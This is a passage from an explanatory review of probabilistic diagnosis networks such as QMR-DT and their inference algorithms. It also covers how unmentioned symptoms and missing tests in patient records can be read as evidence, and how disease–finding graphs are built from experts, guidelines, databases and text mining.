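| 3 | 0.50 | × 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.80 | × 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.985 | × 0.015 |

The absence of a finding nearly rules the disease out if the finding is rated 5, but hardly changes the disease's odds if it is rated 1. If a disease has no arrow to the finding, its odds stay the same.

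A present finding contributes 1 minus the product, and the subtraction makes it impossible to group the factors by disease. How much a disease helps to explain the finding depends on which other diseases the patient has, so the program can no longer update the finding's possible causes one at a time.

### An example with two diseases

In an invented example, diseases A and B each have a prior probability of 0.1. A causes a certain finding with a link strength of 0.8 and B causes it with a link strength of 0.4. There is no leak. The patient could have any of four combinations of diseases:

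| Diseases | Prior | Chance of the finding | Prior × chance present | Prior × chance absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |
| A only | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.072 | 0.018 |
| B only | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.036 | 0.054 |
| Both | 0.01 | 0.88 | 0.0088 | 0.0012 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.1168 | 0.8832 |

The 0.88 comes from noisy-OR: 1 − 0.2 × 0.6. If the finding is present, the probability of A is (0.072 + 0.0088) / 0.1168, or about 0.69. The other results follow in the same way:

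| State of the finding | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| Unobserved | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Absent | 0.022 | 0.063 |
| Present | 0.69 | 0.38 |

The shortcut for absent findings gives the same answer. Multiplying A's prior odds of 1 to 9 by 0.2 gives odds of 0.022, which is also a probability of about 0.022.

If the finding is present and a further test confirms A, the probability of B falls from 0.38 to 0.11, almost back to its prior, because A already accounts for the finding. This effect is called explaining away. If the finding were absent, the probability of B would stay at 0.063 after A was confirmed, because an absent finding doesn't make the two diseases dependent on each other.

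Ruling A out has the opposite effect. If the finding is present, B becomes certain, since nothing else in the example could have caused the finding. A leak of 0.01 would lower the probability of B to 0.82, because the finding might then have occurred without either disease.

An absent finding can also make a disease more likely. Suppose A causes a second finding with a link strength of 0.9, and B never causes it. When the first finding is present, learning that the second is absent lowers the probability of A from 0.69 to 0.18 and raises that of B from 0.38 to 0.84. A program that ignored the absent finding would wrongly rank A above B.

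### Quickscore

Two diseases can be present or absent in four combinations, and 534 diseases in 2⁵³⁴. Shwe and Cooper calculated that going through all 2⁵³⁴ would take more than 10¹⁴⁴ years on a computer that performs 100 billion multiplications a second.

Heckerman's algorithm, Quickscore, gets the exact answer much faster by rewriting present findings in terms of absent ones. For two findings f and g:

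P(f and g both present) = 1 − P(f absent) − P(g absent) + P(f and g both absent)

The last term is there because the two subtractions remove the patients with neither finding twice. Every probability on the right is about absent findings only, so it splits into one factor per disease. For a single finding, with p as a disease's prior probability, it is:

P(f absent) = (1 − q₀) × (1 − p₁q₁) × (1 − p₂q₂) × …

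In the two-disease example, this is 0.92 × 0.96 = 0.8832, the same total as in the table. To find the probability of a disease, Quickscore repeats the sum with that disease fixed as present, multiplies the result by the disease's prior, and divides by the first sum.

Two present findings need four terms, three need eight, and each further one doubles the number. An absent finding only adds a factor for each disease to the existing terms. With n diseases, m⁻ absent findings and m⁺ present ones, the running time grows in proportion to:

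n × m⁻ × 2^(m⁺)

Unobserved findings don't appear in the formula. Nine present findings need 512 terms, which Heckerman typically computed in less than a minute on a Macintosh II. Twenty need about a million terms, and 36 need about 69 billion.

Hard cases often have that many. In *Variational Probabilistic Inference and the QMR-DT Network*, Jaakkola and Jordan (2011) used 48 cases from clinicopathological conferences, where doctors discuss a difficult patient whose diagnosis a pathologist has established. The median case had 36 present findings and the largest had 61. Quickscore took an average of 27 seconds on the four cases with 20 or fewer, but Jaakkola and Jordan estimated that it would average 50 years per case over the whole set on the computers of the time. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more present findings in the same time.

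A better order of calculation can help more. Takikawa and D'Ambrosio expressed noisy-OR in a form that lets a program choose which diseases to deal with first. In a case with 20 present findings, their exact method needed about 175,000 multiplications, while Quickscore passed a limit of two million without finishing. A case with 26 present findings still needed 53 million.

### Faster approximate methods

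Other methods are faster but introduce a small error. *Search-based Methods to Bound Diagnostic Probabilities in Very Large Belief Nets* (Henrion, 2013) describes TopN, which searches for the most probable combinations of diseases. It starts with no diseases and adds one at a time. If adding a disease to a combination doesn't make the combination more probable, TopN can ignore that disease in all larger combinations built from it. This is because of explaining away, which means that adding other diseases never leaves the ignored disease with more to explain.

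Henrion tested TopN on 12 cases small enough for Quickscore to solve exactly. TopN took an average of 18 seconds, and its best estimates were off by about one percentage point. It also gives guaranteed upper and lower limits for each probability, but in some cases these were too far apart to be useful.

TopN relies on the assumption that combinations of more than five or six diseases are too improbable to matter. This may not hold in harder cases. The most probable combinations that Shwe and Cooper found for their two patients contained about ten diseases, although one patient had five diseases and the other had three.

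Jaakkola and Jordan's variational method replaces the formula for a present finding with a simpler one that, like the formula for an absent finding, splits into one factor per disease. The simpler formula never gives too low a probability. Each replacement has an adjustable number, which the program tunes to bring the overall result as close as possible to the true value. The program keeps the exact formula for the findings that the replacement would distort most, for example 12 of them, and handles those with Quickscore.

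The variational method took 0.29 seconds per case on 24 of the 48 hard cases, and a user would have had to read the first 30 diseases on its list to find the 20 most probable. Shwe and Cooper's method draws combinations of diseases at random and weights them by how well they explain the findings. With that method, the user would have had to read the first 70, even when it ran for about nine seconds per case. Nobody had exact answers for these cases, so Jaakkola and Jordan used long runs of the random method as the reference. They chose the 24 cases because two such runs had given results consistent with the variational method's limits. This choice may have favoured their method.

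### How well QMR-DT diagnosed test cases

A program can calculate a network's probabilities correctly and still give the wrong diagnosis, because the network may be wrong. In *Probabilistic Diagnosis Using a Reformulation of the INTERNIST-1/QMR Knowledge Base*, Middleton, Shwe and colleagues tested QMR-DT on 23 teaching cases, each with one correct diagnosis. The average case had 18 present and 20 absent findings. They compared QMR-DT with QMR, the successor to INTERNIST-1, which ranks diseases by a score instead of a probability. They also tested versions of QMR-DT with one part changed at a time. The table shows how many of the 23 correct diagnoses each version ranked first, in the top five and in the top 20.

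| Version | First | Top 5 | Top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QMR | 11 | 21 | 22 |
| QMR-DT | 12 | 18 | 20 |
| QMR-DT, assuming only one disease | 13 | 20 | 23 |
| QMR-DT, same prior for every disease | 10 | 18 | 21 |
| QMR-DT, same leak for every finding | 12 | 14 | 16 |

QMR and QMR-DT did not differ significantly. The one-disease version did slightly better than the full QMR-DT, but every test case had only one disease, as that version assumes. Only the version with uniform leaks was significantly worse. Its leak was 1 in 100,000, so it almost always attributed a present finding to some disease. It moved one correct diagnosis, giant cell arteritis (an inflammation of the arteries), from first place to 352nd.

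QMR was at a disadvantage because its developers designed it for doctors to use interactively, but Middleton and colleagues ran it only once per case. Both programs also had an easier test than they would in a hospital, because Middleton and colleagues excluded the 21 of 62 available cases whose diagnosis was missing from one of the knowledge bases.

*Diagnosis of Multiple Faults* (Heckerman and Shwe, 2013) compares noisy-OR with two simpler models on 20 harder cases, many with several diseases. One model assumes that the patient has exactly one disease. The other updates each disease separately, so one disease explaining a finding never makes another disease less likely. In a case with four true diseases, among the 50 diseases that noisy-OR ranked highest, noisy-OR gave five a probability above 0.5, the separate-update model gave 43, and the one-disease model gave none.

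Heckerman and Shwe concluded that noisy-OR agreed best with the true diagnoses overall, although the one-disease model sometimes did better when the patient had only one disease. But in three cases, noisy-OR ranked the only correct diagnosis 74th, 116th and 212th.

### What happens when negative findings are left out

Takikawa and D'Ambrosio mention that D'Ambrosio's earlier experiments on ten teaching cases ignored all negative findings, with negligible effect. Those experiments compared how many multiplications different methods needed. Absent findings add few multiplications, so the result is unsurprising and does not show that the diagnoses stayed the same. Middleton and colleagues cite a report from QMR's developers that adding negative findings can improve QMR's accuracy even after a user has entered all the positive ones.

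Leaving out ten absent findings, each with a rating of only 2, would make a disease's odds about nine times too high, according to the formula.

Some negative findings lost part of their effect when Middleton and colleagues entered the cases. INTERNIST-1 has more than 40 entries for types of heart murmur but none for heart murmurs in general, so they recorded that a patient had no murmur by marking one common type as absent. This did not lower the odds of diseases that cause only other types, even though the doctor had heard no murmur. Normal test results caused a similar problem. A normal cholesterol level, for example, has to be entered as two absent findings, "increased" and "decreased".

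### What a doctor can check

When QMR-DT gets a case wrong, its developers can look for the arrow or number responsible. In one teaching case, the patient had thyroid cancer, which QMR ranked second and QMR-DT ranked 57th. Shwe and colleagues traced the error to a raised level of the thyroid hormone T3. The network had no arrow from this type of cancer to raised T3, so it gave a higher rank to a thyroid inflammation that does cause it. The writers of the case had intended the patient's use of oral contraceptives to explain the raised T3, but QMR-DT has no arrows between findings, so it could not link the two.

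Shwe and Cooper found a similar gap in one of their cases. The patient had secondary high blood pressure in the lungs, meaning that another condition had caused it. QMR-DT assigned this diagnosis a probability of 0.00066 and assigned 0.99 to the form that arises on its own. Shwe and Cooper attributed this mainly to the lack of arrows between diseases, particularly one from a narrowed heart valve to the secondary form.

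The effect of an absent finding is also easy to display, because it is a single multiplier on the odds of each disease. A doctor who sees that "no fever" has cut the odds of an infection to a fifth can ask whether 80% of patients with that infection really have a fever. The effect of a present finding is harder to display, because it depends on the probabilities of all the other diseases that could have caused the finding.

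### The numbers the network needs

QMR-DT needs 534 priors, 40,740 link strengths and 4,040 leaks. The link strengths take only the five values in the ratings table. The leaks come from another INTERNIST-1 rating, which measures how important it is to explain a finding. INTERNIST-1 had no priors, so the Stanford group estimated them from the records of about 192,000 patients discharged from American hospitals in 1984. Only about 60% of the disease names closely matched a name in those records.

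These numbers do not all have to be precise. In *Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?*, Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues (2013) added random errors to the probabilities in networks for liver and bile diseases. Even large errors had little effect on the average probability the networks gave to the true diseases. But random errors partly cancel out, whereas the uniform leaks in Middleton and colleagues' test were systematically wrong and did real harm.

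Wrongly setting a probability to zero is the most dangerous error, because no evidence can change it. The hospital records listed 3,000 patients with primary aldosteronism, a hormone disorder, and also 3,000 women with it. The figures were too coarse to show the few men, so QMR-DT gave men a prior of zero. When Middleton and colleagues ran a case of the disease in a man, the program gave the correct diagnosis a probability of zero. They then set the number of male patients to 1,000 and ran the case again.

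Choosing a treatment also requires numbers for how good or bad each outcome would be for the patient. *Problem Formulation as the Reduction of a Decision Model* (Heckerman and Horvitz, 2013) gives the example of a patient with a 1% probability of syphilis. A program that only ranks diseases would probably not mention syphilis, but a doctor should still consider it, because penicillin has few side effects and untreated syphilis is severe.

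## What can be inferred from a finding that nobody mentioned?

QMR-DT deletes every unreported finding, which amounts to assuming that silence about a finding is uninformative. In *Learning From What You Don't Observe* (2013, first published in 1998), Peot and Shachter argue that this assumption is often false at the start of a consultation.

Suppose a doctor asks, "What is bothering you today?" and the patient answers, "I have a rash." The doctor can also infer that the patient probably doesn't have clenching chest pain, because most people would mention it. If the doctor had instead asked, "Do you have a rash?" and the patient had said yes, the doctor could not have inferred anything about chest pain. Peot and Shachter call the first question an open probe and the second a closed probe.

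In both consultations, a program would record that a rash is present. If it treats the answer to an open question like the answer to a closed one, it will overestimate the probability of diseases that have nothing to do with rashes, and then ask the patient needless questions to rule them out.

### Report nodes and the silence formula

Peot and Shachter's solution is to add a report node to the network for each symptom. The node is true if the patient mentions the symptom in answer to the open question, either to affirm it or to deny it, and false otherwise. Two numbers describe how it behaves:

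- The reportability P is the probability that the patient mentions the symptom, given that the patient has it.
- The reporting bias B is P divided by the probability that the patient mentions the symptom, given that the patient does not have it.

For a rash, Peot and Shachter suggest P = 0.95 and B = 5. A patient without a rash then has a probability of 0.95 / 5 = 0.19 of saying so. The probabilities of silence follow by subtraction:

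P(silence | rash present) = 1 − P = 0.05

P(silence | rash absent) = 1 − P/B = 0.81

Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio of silence:

(1 − P) / (1 − P/B) = B(1 − P) / (B − P) ≈ 0.06

Silence therefore multiplies the odds of a rash by about 0.06. If patients always mention the symptom when they have it, this ratio is 0 and silence is equivalent to a "no". If they rarely mention it, the ratio is close to 1. The ratio is exactly 1 when B is 1, as QMR-DT assumes.

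For a symptom that patients usually mention, the exact value of B matters little once B is well above 1. With P at 0.95, raising B from 2 to 5 lowers the ratio from 0.10 to 0.06, and no value of B brings it below 0.05. Lowering P to 0.3 with B at 5 raises the ratio to 0.74.

The formula can fill in the "missing" row of the earlier example, in which a finding occurs in 80% of patients with disease D and 20% of patients with disease E. A patient with either disease might have the finding or not, so the program has to add up both possibilities:

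P(silence | D) = 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.202

P(silence | E) = 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.81 = 0.658

Silence lowers the probability of D from 50% to 0.202 / (0.202 + 0.658), or about 23%. An explicit "no" would lower it to 20%. With P = 0.3, silence lowers it only to about 46%.

### Talkative patients and severe symptoms

Some patients list everything and others mention only one complaint. Peot and Shachter account for this by having the program estimate P and B from each patient's answers. Every symptom the patient mentions raises the estimate of P, so silence about a symptom is stronger evidence when the patient is talkative. Mentioning a symptom that is present also raises the estimate of B, while volunteering a denial lowers it.

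They also assume that patients mention severe symptoms more readily than mild ones. In their example, a rash and chest pain each have a single possible cause with a prior probability of 1%. The reportability of the rash is an unknown number x between 0 and 1, and that of chest pain is 2x − x², which is always higher. If the patient mentions only the rash, the probability of a heart attack falls from 1% to 0.18%. If the patient mentions only chest pain, the probability of the rash falls from 1% to 0.4%.

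Both results fit a reporting bias of 10. With that value, and without information about the patient's other answers, silence about chest pain would lower the probability of a heart attack only to about 0.36%. If the patient volunteered a rash, the probability is half that, because someone who mentions a rash would very probably have mentioned any chest pain.

### How much the diagnosis changes

Peot and Shachter tried report nodes on a network for compressed nerves in the hand and arm. They entered three symptoms of cubital tunnel syndrome, in which pressure on a nerve at the elbow causes numbness or pain in the ring and little fingers. More than three-quarters of patients at the clinic the network modelled had a different condition, carpal tunnel syndrome. Without any reporting bias, the network therefore gave carpal tunnel syndrome nearly the same probability as cubital tunnel syndrome.

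They then set P to 0.9 for every symptom and gradually increased B. The probabilities of the competing disorders fell by more than a factor of ten, with the largest drops for disorders that have many obvious symptoms. The method did what its designers intended in this test, but a single constructed case with assumed values for P and B can't show that it makes diagnoses more accurate.

Peot and Shachter themselves doubted that a better model of open questions would change the final diagnosis much. It mainly affects the order of the closed questions that follow. Once the patient answers a closed question about chest pain, that answer replaces anything the program inferred from the patient not mentioning it. But a program that reads a finished note often can't ask questions, so its inferences from unmentioned findings are used directly in the diagnosis.

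Morris (2013), in *Recognition Networks for Approximate Inference in BN2O Networks*, estimated that a complete examination of a QMR-DT patient would show at most a few hundred findings to be present and at least ten times as many to be absent. The published QMR-DT test cases typically list similar numbers of each, so a finding that a case does not mention is more likely to be absent than QMR-DT assumes.

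Morris's correction uses the silence ratio, which is the share of present findings that remain unobserved divided by the same share for absent findings. Nearly all absent findings go unobserved, so the ratio is roughly the share of present findings that are still unobserved. It differs between cases and falls as doctors investigate a patient further. Quickscore leaves out this ratio, so its probabilities, which researchers treated as correct when checking other methods, were somewhat inaccurate.

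### Tests that nobody ordered

Doctors choose which laboratory tests to order, so a missing result can show what a doctor was thinking. Statisticians distinguish three situations, which *Incorporating informatively collected laboratory data from EHR in clinical prediction models* illustrates with laboratory tests:

| Name | What the chance of a missing result depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | Nothing about the patient | The laboratory has a backlog |
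| Missing at random | Only facts in the record | Sicker patients have more tests, and the record shows how sick they are |
| Missing not at random | Also facts that are not in the record | Sicker patients have more tests, but the record doesn't show how sick they are |

A program can safely ignore a gap of the first kind, and one of the second kind if it accounts for the relevant recorded facts. An unmentioned rash belongs in the last row, because the chance that a patient mentions a rash depends on whether there is one. Missing tests often belong there too, since a doctor may order a test because a patient looks ill but not record that reason.

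In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) studied test orders in the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of 272 common tests, whether a patient had the test was associated with survival about three years later, after adjustment for age, sex and race. Patients who had the test were more likely to die for 211 of these tests and less likely for the other 22. The 22 included cholesterol and prostate tests, which doctors there typically ordered at routine check-ups. A missing test can therefore be associated with better or worse survival, depending on the test.

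Agniel and colleagues found that the timing of a test (the hour, the weekday and the interval since the previous test) predicted survival better than its result for 118 of the 174 tests they compared. For example, 85.4% of patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am survived, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 91.4% of those with an abnormally high one, as doctors rarely order blood tests at 4 am for people who are well. The study's models were deliberately simple, and timing would probably add less to a model that included the patients' diagnoses.

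Sicker patients also have more recorded data. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Patients whom anaesthetists had rated severely ill (class 4 on their health scale) had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy patients (class 1).

### How language models treat omitted findings

Language models are much better at detecting what a text contains than what it leaves out. AbsenceBench, a test from 2025, gives a model an original document and an edited copy. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that models found added passages with F1 scores between 86.2% and 99.5%, but their scores fell by an average of 56.9% for deleted passages. Models did better when a placeholder marked each gap.

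Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi (2025), in *Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness*, tested whether placeholders also help a model draw conclusions from missing findings. They gave Qwen-3 models of four sizes the laboratory results from 500 patients' first 48 hours in a coronary care unit, and asked for the probability that each patient would die in hospital. The table shows the log-loss, a measure of error that penalizes confident wrong answers heavily. Lower is better, and a model that always answered "50%" would score 0.693. Model sizes are in billions of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

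| What the prompt contained about unmeasured tests | 4B | 8B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.069 | 0.618 | 0.533 | 0.595 |
| The words "Not measured" | 1.047 | 0.633 | 0.534 | 0.572 |
| An instruction to work out what a gap might mean | 0.878 | 0.609 | 0.568 | 0.644 |
| An explanation of what a gap means | 0.836 | 0.507 | 0.426 | 0.489 |

Writing "Not measured" made almost no difference. Asking the models to work out what a missing finding meant helped the smallest model but made the two largest ones worse. All four models improved when the prompt explained how missing findings relate to the patient's condition, for example that doctors leave out a test when a patient is stable. These models are small and more than a year old, so current ones may infer more without an explanation. Still, the result suggests that marking a finding as missing in a graph is not enough, and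 that the model also needs information about what the gap implies.

Showing the models other patients and their outcomes was a less reliable way to teach this. With 50 examples and the explanation, the smallest model's log-loss fell to 0.391, but the 14B model's rose from 0.426 to 0.515. Some models gave very ill patients far too high a probability of death.

Language models also create new gaps. Hospitals increasingly use them to draft summaries of patients' records, and *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) reports that omitting important information is now the most common failure in such summaries. If a summary does not mention chest pain, the patient may still have reported it and the doctor may have written it down. The paper's detector learns what a summary should include from summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were widely used. This is close to estimating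 reportability from data, although the "reporter" here is the summary's writer, not the patient.

### Can one penalty for silence fit every record?

Strong evidence shows that reporting habits vary widely between patients, clinicians and types of note. This is an objection to applying the same silence ratio to every unmentioned finding. ECR-Agent does something similar when it counts such findings against a disease.

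Whether patients mention a symptom depends partly on how they are asked. Monsen, Lerdal and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison of the prevalence of dry mouth and other symptoms*, compared two questionnaires that a Norwegian palliative care unit gave to patients with advanced cancer. When the form listed dry mouth, 83% of patients reported it. When they had to add it themselves under "Other problem", 3% did. For constipation, which the second form gave as an example of another problem, the figures were 73% and 15%. The forms went to different patients, four years apart, but both groups reported most of the symptoms listed on both forms about equally often. If dry mouth was also equally common in both groups, only about 4% of the patients who had it reported it on the second form. That form had room for just one extra problem, so patients would probably mention more in conversation.

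How often a symptom is recorded also depends on the setting. *Making Symptoms Visible*, a study of children with cancer, found that medical records documented 62.5% of the reports of severe pain that children made in hospital but only 22% of those they made at home. The table below applies these figures to the example with diseases D and E, keeping B at 5 throughout.

| Finding | Reportability P | Silence ratio | Probability of D after silence |
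|---|---|---|---|
| Rash, Peot and Shachter's assumption | 0.95 | 0.06 | 23% |
| A child's severe pain, in hospital | 0.625 | 0.43 | 38% |
| A child's severe pain, at home | 0.22 | 0.82 | 47% |
| Dry mouth, if not listed on the form | 0.04 | 0.97 | Just under 50% |

Small differences in the ratio compound over many findings. Suppose a disease causes each of ten findings with a link strength of 0.5, nothing else causes them, and a note mentions none of them. With P = 0.95, their absence from the note divides the disease's odds by about 560. With P = 0.3, it divides them by about 4. A program that uses the wrong value of P could nearly rule out the correct diagnosis.

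Whether a program finds an entry can depend on the type of document it reads. The audit *Pain and Dyspnea During Acute Exacerbations of Chronic Obstructive Pulmonary Disease* found a pain score in 99% of cases. All the scores were in the daily observation charts, and only 21% of the cases with a score also had a pain assessment in the clinical notes. Breathlessness scores were much rarer and appeared only in the clinical notes. A program that read only the charts would need different silence ratios from one that read only the notes.

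The evidence only partly supports Peot and Shachter's assumption about severity. In *Symptom Evaluation in Palliative Medicine*, Homsi, Walsh and colleagues asked patients at the Cleveland Clinic open questions, then went through a checklist of 48 symptoms. Patients were more likely to volunteer more severe or distressing symptoms, according to *Systematic symptom assessment vs patient report* (2006), a post on the palliative care blog Pallimed. But doctors' notes may not preserve this pattern. In *Feasibility of three times weekly symptom screening in pediatric cancer patients*, symptoms that bothered the children more were generally no more likely to be documented. Four children reported severe nausea or vomiting, and none of their records mentioned it.

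The bias can also run in the opposite direction, with records capturing a symptom's absence more often than its presence. *Computerized history-taking improves data quality for clinical decision-making* (Zakim, Brandberg and colleagues, 2021) compared doctors' records with the answers that 410 patients with chest pain gave to a detailed computer questionnaire at a Stockholm emergency department. The records noted sweating for 14 of the 106 patients who reported it to the computer, and a denial for 187 of the 263 who said they had not been sweating.

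The records also contained 56 denials for patients who had either told the computer the opposite or not answered the question. Even if all 56 belonged to patients who had been sweating, the records would mention sweating, rightly or wrongly, for at most 66% of those who had it and at least 71% of those who didn't. B would then be slightly below 1, and silence would be weak evidence that the patient *had* been sweating, so a program with B = 5 would draw the wrong conclusion from these records. A likely reason is that sweating can be a sign of a heart attack, so doctors make a point of recording that a patient with chest pain has not had it.

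Habits also change over time, sometimes because of the program itself. Groenwold (2020), in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, describes a model that treats a missing cholesterol test as a sign of low risk, because family doctors tend not to test patients who seem healthy. Once doctors know that the model uses cholesterol, they may test more people, which would change what a missing test means.

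Groenwold simulated this with 20,000 artificial patients, half of whom lacked a measurement for reasons related to their risk. Models were compared by their c-statistic, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who has the outcome than to one who does not. A model that used whether the measurement was missing scored 0.699, better than the 0.663 of a model with complete data. When measurements were instead missing by chance, the first model's score fell to 0.541, barely better than guessing. When every patient had a measurement, the first model ranked patients as well as the complete-data model but overestimated their risk by about 10 percentage points on average.

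Morris trained a neural network to diagnose artificial patients, assuming that half of their present findings were unobserved. When the true share was zero or three-quarters, the network did nearly as well as networks trained on the correct share, so a rough correction can still be useful. But the share was the same for every finding in these artificial patients, whereas it varied between findings in the hospital records.

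A program that draws conclusions from unmentioned findings needs separate values for different findings and kinds of record. Comparisons like Zakim and colleagues' can supply these values but would have to be repeated when recording habits change. Without such data, it is safer to leave the odds unchanged and ask the patient.

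## How are disease graphs built from the medical literature?

A program can detect that a finding is missing using only a list of the findings that each disease causes. To calculate a likelihood ratio, it also needs the frequency of each finding in that disease and in competing diseases. Developers take this information from experts' reading of the literature, clinical guidelines, existing databases and automated searches of medical papers, but few of these sources supply all of it.

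### Profiles written by experts

INTERNIST-1, which supplied most of QMR-DT's numbers, began in Pittsburgh in the 1970s. The computer scientist Harry Pople and the physician Jack Myers decided to cover all of internal medicine instead of one specialty, according to Miller, Pople and Myers in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*. The project's physicians wrote a profile of each disease that lists its findings and gives each finding two ratings.

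The Stanford group converted the frequency into QMR-DT's link strengths. The evoking strength, from 0 to 5, measures how strongly a finding should make a doctor suspect a given disease rather than another. *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR* gives loss of appetite as an example of a 0, because it is too widespread to point to any one disease. A 5 means the finding practically proves the disease.

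Evoking strength is an imperfect solution to the problem of competing diseases because it combines several facts in one number. Suppose two diseases each cause a finding in half of their patients, and one disease is ten times as common as the other. The finding then points to the common disease ten times as strongly, although the frequencies are equal. Evoking strength may need to change whenever developers add a disease or when a hospital with different patients adopts the program, while the frequencies can usually stay the same.

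Expert reading is slow. Henrion estimates that a version with 576 diseases and more than 40,000 links took about 25 person-years, or roughly seven links per working day. The profiles also go out of date. When physicians later updated those in QMR, they changed 16% of the entries, most often by correcting a frequency or adding a finding.

The Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) does similar work, mainly for rare diseases. It is a standard vocabulary of abnormal findings, with annotations that link findings to diseases. *The Human Phenotype Ontology project* reports 110,301 annotations for 7,354 diseases in 2013. The HPO team wrote some by hand, and software produced others by matching HPO terms to summaries in OMIM, a catalogue of genetic diseases. By April 2023 the HPO had more than 156,000 annotations, according to *A phenotype-based AI pipeline outperforms human experts in differentially diagnosing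 rare diseases*.

In 2013 only 42% of the annotations included a frequency. Some frequencies are counts. For example, 9 of 43 patients with sialidosis type II, an inherited disorder, had a cherry-red spot in the eye. A count is more useful than a percentage because it also shows how many patients were studied. Nine of 43 is 21%, but with so few patients the true share could plausibly be between 11% and 35%.

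Other annotations give only a frequency class. The table lists the classes from *Explanatory argumentation in natural language for correct and incorrect medical diagnoses*. The last column shows the result of applying QMR-DT's rule for absent findings, with the frequency as the link strength.

| Class | Patients with the finding | Effect of an absent finding on the disease's odds |
|---|---|---|
| Obligate | 100% | × 0 |
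| Very frequent | 80–99% | × 0.20 to × 0.01 |
| Frequent | 30–79% | × 0.70 to × 0.21 |
| Occasional | 5–29% | × 0.95 to × 0.71 |
| Very rare | 1–4% | × 0.99 to × 0.96 |
| Excluded | 0% | × 1 |

The frequency classes are precise enough for findings that are present, since a finding that occurs in 80% of patients with a disease counts almost as much as one that occurs in 99%. They are less precise for absent findings, because the chance that a patient with the disease lacks a "very frequent" finding can be anywhere from 1% to 20%, a twentyfold difference in weight. The "obligate" class is riskier still, because one mistaken "no" in a patient's note would rule out the disease completely.

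Larger studies don't always show which frequency class a finding belongs in. *Expansion of the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) knowledge base and resources* cites a study in which 113 of 146 people with Marfan syndrome had an abnormally deep hip socket. That is 77%, or "frequent", but the margin of error runs from about 70% to 83%, which overlaps "very frequent".

### Graphs made from guidelines

Clinical guidelines set out what a doctor must establish before making a diagnosis. *DiReCT* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2024) turned guidelines for 25 categories of disease into graphs. Each graph starts with a broad diagnosis, such as a suspected acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or a related condition), and branches into more specific ones. "Procedural" edges connect these diagnoses in the order a doctor would consider them. "Supporting" edges connect each diagnosis to the observations it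 requires. The graphs contain 101 diagnoses, of which 65 are final.

The supporting edges run from finding to diagnosis, the direction of a doctor's reasoning, whereas QMR-DT's arrows run from disease to finding. A program that merged the two kinds of graph without checking the direction of the edges would wrongly treat findings as causes of disease, for example headache as a cause of stroke.

Guidelines are a good source of absent findings because some diagnoses require a finding to be absent. For example, doctors diagnose one common type of heart attack partly from a heart tracing that lacks a pattern called persistent ST elevation. But a list of requirements doesn't give the share of patients who have each finding, so it can't supply a likelihood ratio.

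A guideline graph also relies on tests that may not have been done for a given patient. Nine physicians compared Wang and colleagues' graphs with 511 hospital notes, marking the observations that supported each diagnosis. Seventy-three notes lacked an observation that the guideline required for the final diagnosis, so the physicians added a plausible one. Using the full graph, GPT-4 turbo correctly diagnosed 26% of the 73 original notes and 59% of the completed ones.

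Across all the notes, the full graph did little to improve GPT-4 turbo's accuracy. The model was right in 61.1% of cases with the full graph, 61.0% with only the procedural edges and 63.6% with just a list of possible diagnoses. But the full graph brought its explanations closer to the physicians'. When the model and the physicians picked out the same observation, their reasoning agreed 64.5% of the time with the full graph and 18.6% with the list. The prompts also differed, so the comparison is rough, and the model dates from 2023.

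### Merged databases

Developers can save years of reading by combining existing databases. PrimeKG, which Chandak and colleagues published in 2023, combines 20 of them. It uses one type of edge for findings that a disease produces and another for findings that are absent in that disease.

Talukder, Schriml and colleagues (2022), in *Diseasomics*, built a merged graph for health workers in places with few doctors. They worked in five steps:

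1. Take 10,597 diseases from the Disease Ontology, a standard list.
2. Fetch each disease's Wikipedia page, and fill gaps from PubMed and textbooks.
3. Run MetaMap, a program that recognises medical terms, and keep the signs, symptoms, diseases and other findings.
4. Merge terms with similar meanings, which left 11,188 concepts.
5. Add two existing graphs, including one that Rotmensch, Halpern and colleagues (2017), in *Learning a Health Knowledge Graph from Electronic Medical Records*, had derived from emergency-room notes.

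The result has 59,467 edges between diseases and findings, or fewer than six per disease. QMR-DT has about 76.

Talukder and colleagues report an accuracy of 84.56% for their graph. They first asked three junior doctors, two dentists and a nurse to list possible diagnoses for 100 combinations of symptoms, but the answers varied too much to compare with the graph. Two of the paper's authors, both senior doctors, then judged the graph's results for 200 random combinations. They accepted 805 of the 890 diseases it returned, or 90%. For 75 combinations the graph returned nothing, and in 64 of those the doctors thought there should have been a diagnosis. The 84.56% figure combines both kinds of result, which obscures the more serious problem that the graph wrongly returned nothing for 32% of the combinations.

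The program returns only diseases linked to every symptom entered, so one missing edge is enough to remove a disease. For fever, coughing up blood and night sweats, it finds 474, 36 and 44 diseases respectively, and returns the three that appear on every list: pneumonia, tuberculosis and heart cancer. If the graph contained 80% of the true links, a disease that causes all three symptoms would appear only about half the time.

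Talukder and colleagues later used a program to predict missing links from the pattern of existing ones. It predicted links between three lung tumours and coughing up blood, and the literature confirmed all three. Until someone adds those links, the search above can't return any of these tumours, because it treats any link missing from the graph as false (a closed-world reading).

### Text mining and language models

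Text mining can cover far more papers than a team of readers. *The Human Phenotype Ontology* (2015) describes a program that searched more than five million PubMed abstracts for HPO terms. The program produced 132,006 annotations for 3,145 common diseases, based on how often each finding appeared with a disease. Because the program counted abstracts rather than patients, a rare complication will look more typical than a routine cough if authors write about it more often.

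Counting also doesn't distinguish causes from things that appear together. *Disease causality extraction based on lexical semantics and document-clause frequency* (2017) tries to do so by using 105 terms that express causation to find links among 195 common diseases in 6.6 million abstracts. Only 43,248 abstracts, or 0.7%, were usable.

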